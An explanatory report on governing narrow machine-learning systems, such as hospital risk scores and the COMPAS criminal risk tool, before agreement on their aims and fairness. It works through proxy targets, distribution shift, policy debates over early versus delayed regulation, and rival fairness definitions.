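# Governing narrow learning systems already in use, before agreement on their aims, ethics and safety

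## Narrow learning systems and what remains unsettled about them

A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from hand-written rules. A narrow system is a learning system built or configured for one kind of task, such as scoring loan applicants. Courts, employers, hospitals, carmakers, welfare offices and social media companies all use narrow systems, some of them for many years. The organisation that builds a system is its developer (EU law uses the word provider), and the organisation that uses it on people is its deployer. One organisation can be both, as when a bank builds its own credit score.

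Governance means the laws, standards, institutions and internal procedures through which people decide whether and how to use a system. *SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the technical side of the subject, describes governance as balancing risks and benefits in a way that "supposes that society has defined norms". For many narrow systems, society has defined no such norms or has defined conflicting ones. People disagree about what the systems should aim at, which errors are fair, how much danger is tolerable and what counts as competent practice. Whether governance should start anyway is a hard question, and it is easier to think about by following one system from design to use.

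### How a narrow system works

A hypothetical hospital group has 10,000 patients with chronic illnesses and can afford to have a nurse phone some of them every week. It wants to offer the calls to the patients who will need the most care next year.

The developer first has to choose a target. No database records "need", but the billing records are complete, so the developer picks "costs more than $20,000 next year". This is a proxy target, a measurable quantity that a developer makes a system predict or maximise in place of what people want. Cost is known to be a misleading proxy for need. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) recounts how a model predicting cost can rank healthier white patients above sicker Black patients. Patients who have trouble getting to a doctor have smaller bills than equally sick patients who don't, so a model could predict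 every bill correctly and still misestimate need.

Next comes the fitting. The developer takes old records (age, diagnoses, prescriptions, visits), pairs each with the following year's bill, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the predictions match the bills as well as they can. A loss function measures the mismatch. With cross-entropy, a common choice, the loss for a patient who did turn out expensive is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to that outcome. At p = 0.9 the loss is 0.11; at p = 0.1 it is 2.30, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. Training repeats one small correction many times over:

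new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

where η sets the size of the step. Illness, fairness and the nurse appear nowhere in this procedure. It reduces the loss on the chosen target and does nothing else. The developer then tests the model on records held back from training.

The system gives each patient a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to set the threshold above which the hospital offers the nurse. The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome, which in this hospital is 10%, or 1,000 patients. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system flags.

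| | Higher threshold, base rate 10% | Lower threshold, base rate 10% | Higher threshold, base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive patients flagged | 700 of 1,000 | 850 of 1,000 | 140 of 200 |
| Other patients flagged | 900 of 9,000 | 2,250 of 9,000 | 980 of 9,800 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Share of flagged patients who turn out expensive | 44% | 27% | 12.5% |

With a false positive rate of 10%, more than half of the flagged patients in the first column are false alarms, because there are nine times as many patients who are not expensive as patients who are. Lowering the threshold finds 150 more expensive patients and adds 1,350 false alarms. The hospital cannot choose between the columns from the data alone, because the choice depends on what a nurse costs and how bad it is to miss someone.

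The third column shows what happens when the group buys a chain of clinics with younger patients and runs the same model there. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the cases it meets in use. Even if the model separates the two kinds of patient as well as before, only one flagged patient in eight now turns out expensive. (In practice the error rates would probably change too.) The usual test on held-back records does not detect this, because those records come from the old hospital. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) quotes the statistician David Hand, who says the assumption that future cases resemble the training data is "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024), which discusses a US pretrial risk tool, treats the problem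 as unsolved and finds it in most predictive tools whose subjects differ from the training population.

Once the nurses start phoning patients, the system's decisions begin to affect its later data, which is known as feedback. Suppose the calls work, and half of the 700 correctly flagged patients stay under $20,000. The year's records now show 350 expensive patients among the 1,600 flagged, or 22% where the hospital expected 44%, and the model looks poor because the programme succeeded. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) describes this as a tension between forecasting people's outcomes and steering them towards better ones. If the developer refits the model on that year's records without accounting for the calls, patients of this kind will appear to cost little, and the next version may stop flagging the people the nurses were helping.

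Feedback can also make a prediction come true, as when a lender charges risky borrowers more and the higher payments push some of them into default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, point out that such effects often show up as distribution shift, so a deployer may attribute a change the system caused to outside events. Retraining may stop altering the model simply because the model's own decisions keep producing data that fit it, so this stability is not reassuring. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes such stable points.

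### Four kinds of disagreement

The hospital's staff could quarrel about this system in at least four ways:

- Aims, or what to optimise. Should the hospital look for the costliest patients, the sickest, or those whom a weekly call would help most?
- Ethics, or who may bear which errors. May it miss more patients in one neighbourhood in order to miss fewer overall?
- Safety, or how much risk is acceptable. How many avoidable emergencies a year among unflagged patients are too many, given that doctors choosing by hand also missed some?
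- Best practice, or how to test and run the system. Should someone recheck the model monthly or yearly, on whose records, and who may switch it off?

Keeping these four questions apart is useful because different things would settle them. A trial could show that monthly checks catch faults that yearly checks miss, but it could not show that the sickest patients should come before the ones a nurse can help most. Safety involves both kinds of question, since the number of missed emergencies is a matter of fact but whether that number is tolerable is a value judgment. The four also affect one another, since a new target changes who gets flagged and therefore who bears the errors. People often argue about one question in terms of another, so a complaint that a model is inaccurate may really be about its target.

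Surveys can make the disagreement look smaller than it is. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) compared a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers with a 2018 survey of 2,000 US adults. Both groups placed data privacy, mass surveillance and the safety of autonomous vehicles among the five issues most important for companies and governments to manage. The answers are old, and only 17% of the researchers invited took part. A larger limitation is that people can agree an issue is very important and still want different things done about it. One may want driverless cars to be as safe as an average driver, while another wants them ten times safer.

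Agreement on best practice has come slowly, though it is the most technical of the four and might seem the easiest to settle. Many proposals include a bias audit, which tests whether a system's outputs differ between groups such as sexes or races, and post-market monitoring, the duty to track how a system performs after its sale or first use. It is harder to agree on details such as which groups to compare, how to measure the difference, and how large a gap counts as a failure. In Europe, those who follow a harmonised standard, a type of technical standard, are legally presumed to comply. Only one such standard for the AI Act had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it keeps up to date.

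### Easier to govern, and harder

A narrow system usually comes with a stated use. EU law calls this the intended purpose, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) locate in the developer's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. With a stated use, a tester can check whether a score finds the patients the developer promised it would find in a particular hospital. The affected group is also known, so the hospital could write to all 10,000 patients. Often a regulator already knows the field. Banks, for example, have used machine learning for many years, and DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that existing financial law already places strict rules on such models.

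General-purpose models lack most of this. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is one that people can use for many tasks its developer did not specify. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that because such models are used across many sectors, it is hard for developers and regulators even to track what a given model is used for, and so very hard to test it fully before release.

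Narrow systems are harder to regulate in one respect, though, because their developers and users are harder to identify. Developing a leading general-purpose model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so there are few developers and a regulator can easily list them. One analyst with a laptop may be able to build a hospital's risk score. Schools, clinics, letting agents and small employers can all buy or build similar systems, and many have no staff who could test them. Reliable counts of these deployers are hard to find.

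Much of the use is also hidden, sometimes from the deployers themselves. DLA Piper reports that financial firms still struggle to map their systems and decide which of them legally count as AI. If a bank with a compliance department has that difficulty, an applicant rejected by one of those systems has little chance of knowing what happened. In other cases, a person formally makes the decision, which obscures the system's role. The European Commission's draft gives the example of a background-check tool for job applicants. A caseworker reviews the files, but in high-volume hiring a "high risk" flag may remove an applicant before the caseworker opens their file.

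New rules tend to exempt systems already in use. According to the European Commission, the AI Act's duties apply to high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This is understandable, because pulling a working system out of a bank or a hospital is expensive and has risks of its own. But it gives private owners a reason to leave ageing models alone, and those models are the most exposed to distribution shift.

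International work on AI safety offers limited help with narrow systems because much of it now focuses on other kinds of AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts narrow systems such as self-driving cars out of scope. Bengio and colleagues cover only general-purpose AI and have dropped bias and privacy, which their 2025 edition covered. This division of labour is reasonable if others take up the remaining work, which in practice falls mostly to sector regulators, courts and local legislatures.

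### Where narrow ends

Bengio and colleagues define narrow AI as a system designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. The definition is harder to apply to systems that are neither clearly narrow nor clearly general. They class AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of that type to many related problems, but others could reasonably call it narrow. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that narrow AI has too many operational definitions and too little theory to unite them.

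Defining narrow systems as whatever falls short of general intelligence would be no improvement, because any law that used the definition would be open to the dispute over what general intelligence is. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, call the term artificial general intelligence "frustratingly nebulous" and propose their own standard: the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. Others see no settled standard. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) records the view that current commercial models already have a kind of general intelligence, as well as the view that no machine ever will. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that more evidence about what models can do will not end the dispute, because calling something intelligent is partly an appraisal.

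The AI Act avoids this problem by defining a general-purpose model without reference to human-level ability. *General-purpose AI models*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the definition requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. When such a model becomes part of a system for a particular purpose, the rules for that purpose apply too. If a recruiter asks a large language model to pick the best twenty of 400 CVs, the model is general but the use is hiring, which the Act treats as high-risk under rules that apply from December 2027. Having a person review the shortlist does not change that classification. Under the European Commission's non-binding draft, the duties fall on the model's developer if its marketing presents the product as fit for everything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Under the same draft, a deployer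 who turns a system outside the high-risk class to such a use can take on the developer's duties.

Two examples in the European Commission's draft show that high-risk classification depends more on a tool's use than on its technology. A tool that only writes job descriptions from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications is exempt from the high-risk class, but a tool of the same type is high-risk if it also scores candidates' CVs against the description it wrote.

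This report also classifies systems by their use, so a general-purpose model applied to one kind of decision about people counts as a narrow system for that decision. The drawback is that a recruiter using such a model can test its shortlists but cannot repair a fault in the model itself, and usually cannot find out much about its training data. The same fault may affect the shortlists of every other employer who uses that model.

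## The arguments for and against governing before agreement

### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

The best-known argument for acting early comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge observed that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Using the technology reveals its harms but also makes it hard to change. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the conclusion that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

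The hospital group that scores patients to decide whom a nurse should phone would face this dilemma. In the first month it can drop a badly chosen target with a few weeks' work. Five years later the nurses' rotas, the budget and a software contract depend on the score, and the doctors who used to pick patients by hand have left or lost the habit. Collingridge called this process entrenchment, and used the term control cost for the expense of correcting a mistaken decision.

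Legal scholars describe a related "pacing problem", in which legislators work slowly, from a fixed picture of a technology, while companies deploy it fast. Pöhler, Diepold and Wallach (2024), in *A Practical Multilevel Governance Framework for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, take the idea from the law professor Gary Marchant, whose remedies include regular reviews and sunset clauses, under which a law expires on a set date unless legislators renew it. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, blames the gap partly on dysfunctional government and partly on a public that absorbs new tools quickly and expects better ones. A legislature that could pass a statute in a week would have no pacing problem, but it still wouldn't know what the statute should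 forbid.

So the dilemma supports early rules less firmly than people who cite it tend to assume, because half of it is a reason to wait. Collingridge himself advised making decisions that are easy to reverse, by keeping alternatives alive, avoiding large fixed costs and watching for errors long after launch. Following this advice, the hospital might try the score in two clinics while doctors elsewhere keep choosing without it. Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected this part of Collingridge's work. They also criticise him for wanting the people a technology affects to have a say without explaining how to identify them or give them real influence.

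The dilemma is also less severe in practice than in theory. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, compared it with some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Regulators did well where a new technology did harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine produced exhaust that chemists already understood. They struggled where scientists had only just discovered how the harm occurred, where it depended on how people would react, or where the technology was hard to define. Parson puts artificial intelligence in the last group, but many narrow systems look easier to regulate. A CV screener that passes over women, for example, does a familiar kind of harm that employment law already forbids. A system that ranks social media posts is harder to regulate because its effects depend on how millions of users and publishers adapt to it.

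The successes Parson cites mostly involve pollutants that an inspector can measure, but when a screener wrongly rejects an applicant, there is nothing similar to measure. Regulating late also works only if the damage done in the meantime is reversible. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before cleaning them up, and Parson counts this as a success only if the environment can recover.

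### Who decides when no rule does

Waiting also leaves the hospital to settle the disputed questions itself, which the dilemma does not take into account. The hospital cannot run its score without a target and a threshold, so someone there must choose both on the first day.

Suppose a place on the phone programme costs the hospital $1,000. For a patient who would otherwise have become expensive, the calls save the hospital $4,000 on average and spare the patient suffering that an outsider might value at $6,000. Let p be the patient's probability of becoming expensive. A hospital that counts only its own money offers a place when

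p × $4,000 > $1,000, which means p > 0.25

and a hospital that also counts the suffering offers one when

p × $10,000 > $1,000, which means p > 0.10.

Patients who score between 0.10 and 0.25 get a call only under the second rule. People could argue for years about whether $6,000 is the right figure. In the meantime, a hospital minding its budget uses zero, which hardly anyone would defend.

In *The Law of the Horse*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1999) lists four things that constrain what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the built world, such as walls and highways. Online, code plays the role of architecture, and the programmers who write it choose which values to build in. Lessig asks the reader to imagine a shop where a guard writes down each customer's name and an employee follows them around, timing how long they look at things. A customer would notice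 and could leave. A website can do the same invisibly, so its visitors don't get that choice. People scored by a narrow system are often in the same position, because they don't know there is a score to object to.

This argument shows that waiting is not neutral, but it doesn't show that a regulator would choose better than the hospital, and some deployers do care about the people they score. The problem also predates the software, since doctors used to decide who got help by unwritten habits that no one had voted on either. The model does apply the same criteria to all 10,000 patients, and its choices are easier to inspect if someone has the right to do so.

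### Agreement on a rule without agreement on the reasons

People with different beliefs must be able to accept a rule that comes before agreement. Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, noticed that courts produce such rules all the time. His *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes people who agree on a result and on a modest reason for it while disagreeing about fundamental principle. When they get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

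Labour law is an example. Sunstein (1994) notes in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* that people support legal protection of unions for different reasons. Some think unions are democratic, some that they keep industrial peace, and others that they protect basic rights. Suppose three judges, each holding one of these views, hear the case of a worker fired for organising a union.

1. If they start by asking what unions are for, they will get nowhere.
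2. So they ask something narrower: may an employer dismiss a worker for organising? All three say no.
3. They look for the least ambitious reason they share, perhaps that the labour statute forbids employers to punish organising, and they write that in the judgment.
4. They leave the rest out. No judge has given up a belief or attacked a colleague's.

The judges may later face a case that they cannot decide using the modest reason, such as a strike that threatens industrial peace. They then have to turn back to theory, and they may disagree.

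Written rules can work in the same way. Sunstein's examples include a 60 mph speed limit, which drivers can accept without a theory of criminal punishment, and disability benefits, which officials pay under a fixed definition of disability although nobody has settled which disabled people deserve what. The lectures open with Justice Stephen Breyer's answer when asked why the US Sentencing Commission had relied on past sentences instead of working out a rational scale. He said that it couldn't work one out, because there were good arguments pointing in opposite directions. This example is awkward for anyone who wants to apply the idea to learning systems, because relying on past practice avoids disputes among those drafting the rule but also carries old injustices forward, much as a model does when its developer fits it to old decisions.

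The philosopher John Rawls had a similar idea, the overlapping consensus, in which people with different religious and moral doctrines endorse the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. In Sunstein's account, Rawls looks for agreement on abstractions among people who may differ about particular cases, while Sunstein himself looks for the reverse. For the hospital, an overlapping consensus might be that all patients matter equally, and an incompletely theorized agreement might be that someone must compare missed patients across neighbourhoods every three months.

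Sunstein's argument fits courts best, because a judge has to decide the case, usually soon, while a legislature can decline to act. The hospital is more like a court, because it has to choose somebody to phone on Monday.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) brought the idea to AI policy. They were concerned about a split between researchers worried about present harms, such as biased software, and researchers worried about much more powerful future systems. They propose that the two camps set their dispute aside where it is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. For instance, both camps could support rules against AI-made disinformation, one to protect people now and the other to keep society able to reason about later dangers. Stix and Maas also cite the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 and set shared standards for experiments with recombinant DNA, and a public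 quarrel among nanotechnologists in 2003 that arguably reduced that field's political influence.

Stix and Maas acknowledge several weaknesses. An agreement of this kind can be brittle, because nobody has worked out its limits, and a new development may suddenly put the parties on opposite sides. It is also a stopgap, and settling quickly on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led everyone to a better one. Stix and Maas admit they are assuming that AI problems are urgent and that the disagreements are intractable, and that others could dispute either assumption. They also worry about vagueness. People can act on an agreement to set up a certification scheme with named safety tests, but a promise that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" may only hide the dispute.

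Their paper gives little attention to disputes in which the two sides want different outcomes. Both of its camps want AI to benefit society, and they differ about which dangers come first. A landlord who buys a tenant-screening score and a tenant rejected because of it have opposed interests, and moving to a more particular question may make their quarrel worse. Agreements like Sunstein's seem most likely on matters where neither side gives up much, such as keeping records or telling people that a score exists.

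### The case for waiting

Thierer calls the opposite policy permissionless innovation. In an interview with the writer Jared Meyer, Thierer says that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, as a new drug might. Thierer's main argument for this, in the Mercatus Center book *Permissionless Innovation*, is that if officials write policy around hypothetical worst cases, people run fewer experiments and society learns less about what works.

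Early rules can also long outlast the fears behind them. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who claims that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. Parson counts nuclear power and civil aviation among the successes of risk control, but grants that they may carry too much precaution. Both could be right, because an industry can be very safe and much smaller than it should be. Parson also notes that air pollution from US coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010. If strict nuclear rules kept some of those plants running in place of reactors, the rules contributed to some of those deaths. A badly drafted rule for hospital scores could likewise leave patients with a worse method.

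A more everyday objection is that regulation burdens small firms. Thierer's testimony to the 2025 House hearing *AI at a Crossroads* quotes the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful", since a large company can hire people to fill in forms. In the United States, the forms may also differ from state to state. The R Street Institute (2025), a think tank, therefore supported a "learning period" that would put new AI rules on hold, modeled on the hands-off internet policy of the 1990s. R Street's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be 'reckless'* reports a hearing at which Thierer pointed to a 1998 law that barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access. Other experts at the hearing opposed a sweeping federal override of state law.

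The paperwork objection is strong for narrow systems because many of their deployers are small. But without rules, small deployers depend on the seller's claims. A legislature can put the testing duty on the developer, who does the work once for all customers. The comparison with internet taxes is weaker. A state that waits three years to collect a tax loses little except revenue, but three years is long enough for a scoring system to become entrenched. The state also learns very little from a learning period unless somebody is required to record what happens during it.

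Legislators may also regulate the wrong thing. Parson recalls that researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning, because the science soon moved past the boundaries in the drafting. Recent AI law gives this objection some support, since Colorado has replaced its broad AI statute and the European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) holds that the instinct to legislate is sometimes sensible but more often "outruns its justification".

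*Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996) is the classic statement of the view that no new law may be needed. Frank Easterbrook, a US federal judge, recalled that the University of Chicago's law school was proud of having no course on the law of the horse. Someone who studied only cases of people kicked by horses would never understand the law of injuries, and he thought the same was true of computer networks. Courts had not even worked out how copyright applied to photocopiers, so lawyers had little chance with a technology that was changing much faster. He concluded that they should do "by and large, nothing" and let people make their own arrangements. But his full proposal also included clearer property rights, better ways for people to bargain, and first rules that are easy to reverse. This last idea is close to Collingridge's advice, although the two started from very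 different politics.

People who make this argument today cite laws that already apply. In written testimony to a House committee, Thierer lists civil rights law, product recalls, product defects law and the rules against unfair and deceptive practices. He also quotes the Massachusetts attorney general, who said in 2024 that the state's existing protections apply to AI systems as they would to anything else. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) welcomes the Trump administration's proposed federal framework because it relies on existing legal doctrines, but finds it short on detail.

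Existing law covers a good deal, and any sensible framework would start from it. But Easterbrook's remedy depends on bargaining, which requires both parties to know what they are trading. An author and a reader can agree on a price for a copy, but a job applicant cannot bargain over a score nobody has mentioned. The applicant can't easily sue over it either, since a discrimination claim requires evidence that the employer or the developer holds. It is also odd to cite existing law as a reason to wait for agreement, because people adopted civil rights statutes while disagreeing, as they still do, about what equality demands. Anyone who says those statutes are enough has accepted governing before agreement, and the remaining dispute is whether narrow systems need additions to them, such as a duty to disclose.

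The case for waiting is strongest on questions of fact, such as how often a hospital should recheck its model, where a rule that set the interval too early could do harm. It is much weaker on questions of value, because more evidence will not settle them.

### What agreement on principles achieved

In the late 2010s governments, companies and professional bodies tried to reach the agreement first. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena (2019), in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, collected 84 documents setting out principles for AI and coded what each one contained. Five principles dominated:

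| Principle | Documents mentioning it, of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

No principle appeared in every document. More seriously, the documents differed over what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they bound and how to apply them. Transparency could mean publishing source code or merely telling people that a system exists. In Sunstein's terms, these were agreements on abstractions, which leave the hard decisions to whoever applies them. Legislators setting up regulatory agencies have likewise agreed that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and left officials to decide what that required. Those officials had legal powers, which the people who wrote AI principles mostly lacked.

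Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*, explained why the gap would be hard to close. Many of the documents, like medical ethics, rested on a few broad principles. But medicine also has a shared aim, the patient's health, and doctors owe a duty to the patient. The profession has a long history, tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, and bodies that can take away a licence. AI development had none of these in comparable form. The analyst who built the score, for example, answers to an employer or a customer.

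Pöhler and colleagues list further complaints about voluntary guidelines, including unrepresentative drafting committees and advice too abstract for an engineer to follow. They still consider the guidelines useful, because insurers, research funders and publishers can make compliance a condition of doing business. Legislators also drew vocabulary from the principles, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act refers to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. Still, it is hard to find a deployed system that its owner withdrew because of a principle alone. This experience suggests that agreement on principles is not enough for governance and does not have to come first.

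### Whether a system works, and acting under uncertainty

Much of the writing on principles assumes that the systems do what their developers say. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that this is often false, and that people should ask whether a system works before they debate the ethics of its working well. Their first example is Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, which wrongly accused more than 20,000 people. They then sort failures by origin. Some systems attempt an impossible task, such as reading criminality from a face; others have engineering faults, break down in use, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. People can object to a fraud detector that is usually wrong without a theory of justice, and consumer protection and product liability law already give them ways to do so.

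This is probably the best case for a rule that can come before agreement, but it does not fully avoid the dispute about aims, because whether the hospital's model works depends on what the hospital wanted from it. A regulator can still hold the developer to a stated claim without settling that dispute. If the developer claims in its brochure that the model finds the patients who need the most care, testing how well it predicts their medical bills is not enough.

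Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, consider the wider question of how to make policy when people cannot agree even on forecasts. They doubt that anyone can put meaningful probabilities on the largest risks, so they distrust policies that help only if one prediction comes true. They prefer measures that do some good under several predictions, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and research into how people actually use AI, and they treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. They also want resilience, the ability of society to absorb failures and recover from them. Their own forecast, that AI will transform society gradually over decades, is disputed. Most of their advice would still apply if the forecast were wrong, although much faster change would leave less time to recover from failures.

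The two camps disagree partly about facts, which differ from one system to another. Three questions help to assess a particular case.

The effects of delaying governance include the harm a system did to people while nobody governed it, and the expense of changing it once an organisation had come to depend on it. They also include any benefit of waiting, such as evidence that kept legislators from passing a bad rule.

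A rule can work before people agree on aims and ethics if enforcing it does not require settling what they disagree about. An inspector can enforce a duty to log every score without defining fairness, but must choose a definition before enforcing a duty to be fair.

A mistaken rule may be hard to undo. An expiry date helps, but rules become entrenched, as technologies do, once companies have paid to comply and consultants earn a living from the audits. Whether a mistake can be undone also depends on how the rule affected people. A city can quickly repeal a reporting form, but if its rule kept a useful medical device off the market for five years, repeal would not undo the harm to patients who went without it.

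## Criminal risk scores and rival definitions of fairness

US courts were already using risk scores when researchers showed, in 2016, that two reasonable definitions of a fair score contradict each other. Probation and parole departments adopted the scores first, to plan supervision and treatment. Judges later consulted them when setting bail and passing sentence, decisions in which an error can keep someone locked up for years.

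### What COMPAS predicts

The best-known score is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe (now equivant) designed it for corrections departments. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes the report a judge receives. One part lists the defendant's needs, such as housing or treatment for substance abuse. The other has three bars showing the risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending at all and of violent reoffending. Each bar runs from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

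The inputs come from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the 2016 investigation that made COMPAS famous, counted 137 questions. Criminal history matters most, and changeable factors such as criminal associates and drug use matter less. Northpointe told ProPublica that education and employment also count, but it keeps the exact calculation secret. Race is not one of the questions, though several answers correlate with it.

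A score describes people with similar records, and the defendant may be unlike most of them. Wisconsin's corrections department tells its staff that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence, even without a violent offence.

Like the hospital's model that predicted bills, COMPAS predicts a proxy. No database records who commits crimes, so the people who build and test these scores count arrests. In a 2009 study of its own score, Northpointe counted a new arrest that led to fingerprints, a charge and a court filing. This measure misses every crime the police never solve and includes some people who did nothing. If police patrol one district twice as heavily as another, two people who behave identically, one in each district, will have different chances of rearrest. Each arrest also goes into the record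 used to calculate the person's next score.

Courts use COMPAS at several stages. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Wisconsin's corrections department chose it for statewide use in 2012, and judges there see the scores in the report they read before sentencing.

### Two readings of Broward County

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters tested the score. They used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They matched names and birth dates to court and jail records, and found errors in about 4% of a sample they checked by hand. They then compared scores with outcomes for the 7,214 people with two years of follow-up, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending and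 a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Scored medium or high, among those not rearrested (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Scored low, among those rearrested (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
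| Rearrested, among those scored medium or high | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica drew its conclusion from the two middle rows. Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been scored as risky. Among people who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score.

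Northpointe responded by pointing to the last row of the table. The company showed that a flagged defendant was about equally likely to reoffend whether Black or white, a property called predictive parity (Chouldechova, 2017, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*). Other critics of ProPublica checked each score separately and found that COMPAS also treated the races alike by a second test, calibration, which requires a given score to mean about the same risk in both groups.

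Some critics also said ProPublica had set the cutoff too low by counting medium scores as predictions of crime. ProPublica did so because Northpointe's own guide says supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. Chouldechova tried the whole range of cutoffs, including the higher one the critics preferred, and the error rates stayed unequal.

Northpointe's defence is weaker for sex than for race. In Broward County, 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with a high score, so the same label meant a lower risk for women. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but the county didn't use it. The county, as the deployer, was at fault, and its use of the scores was unfair even by Northpointe's own definition.

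### Why both sides can be right

Chouldechova showed that the two findings about race follow from each other. Call the base rate p, the share of flagged people who reoffend PPV (positive predictive value), and the share of reoffenders whom the score misses FNR (false negative rate). In a group of N people:

1. There are pN reoffenders, and the score flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them.
2. For every correctly flagged person there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying gives the number of false alarms, pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
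3. Dividing the false alarms by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

The N cancels, leaving

false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people that differ only in their base rates.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
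| Reoffenders flagged | 300 of 500 | 180 of 300 |
| Others flagged | 200 of 500 | 120 of 700 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The same share of flagged people reoffend in both groups, and the score flags the same share of reoffenders in both. Yet someone who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group. This difference arises without any prejudice in the calculation. The first group has more reoffenders to flag, so at a fixed PPV it also has more false alarms, and these fall on a smaller number of people who would not reoffend.

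A court could insist on equal error rates instead. To reach a 40% false positive rate in the second group, with 180 reoffenders still flagged, the score would have to flag 280 people who won't reoffend. Only 39% of the flags in that group would then be correct, against 60% in the first. A judge who knew this would have good reason to take a flag less seriously for someone in the second group, and a fair score should prevent that.

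At about the same time, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) reached a parallel result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, using the scores themselves and no cutoff. They showed that if a score is calibrated, the two groups' average scores cannot match both among people who reoffend and among people who don't, unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Broward County was far from both exceptions, with base rates of 51% and 39% and a score that ranked a random pair of defendants correctly about 64% of the time.

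So more data or a better model of the ordinary kind would not have ended the quarrel between ProPublica and Northpointe. They agreed on nearly all the numbers and disagreed about who should bear the errors. Northpointe's definition suits a judge, who sees a 7 on a page and needs it to mean the same thing for everyone. ProPublica's suits a defendant who is not going to reoffend and wants to know the chance of being treated as though he will. (Equal shares flagged in each group would be another definition, similar to the four-fifths rule for hiring, but Chouldechova finds it hard to justify for predicting crime.)

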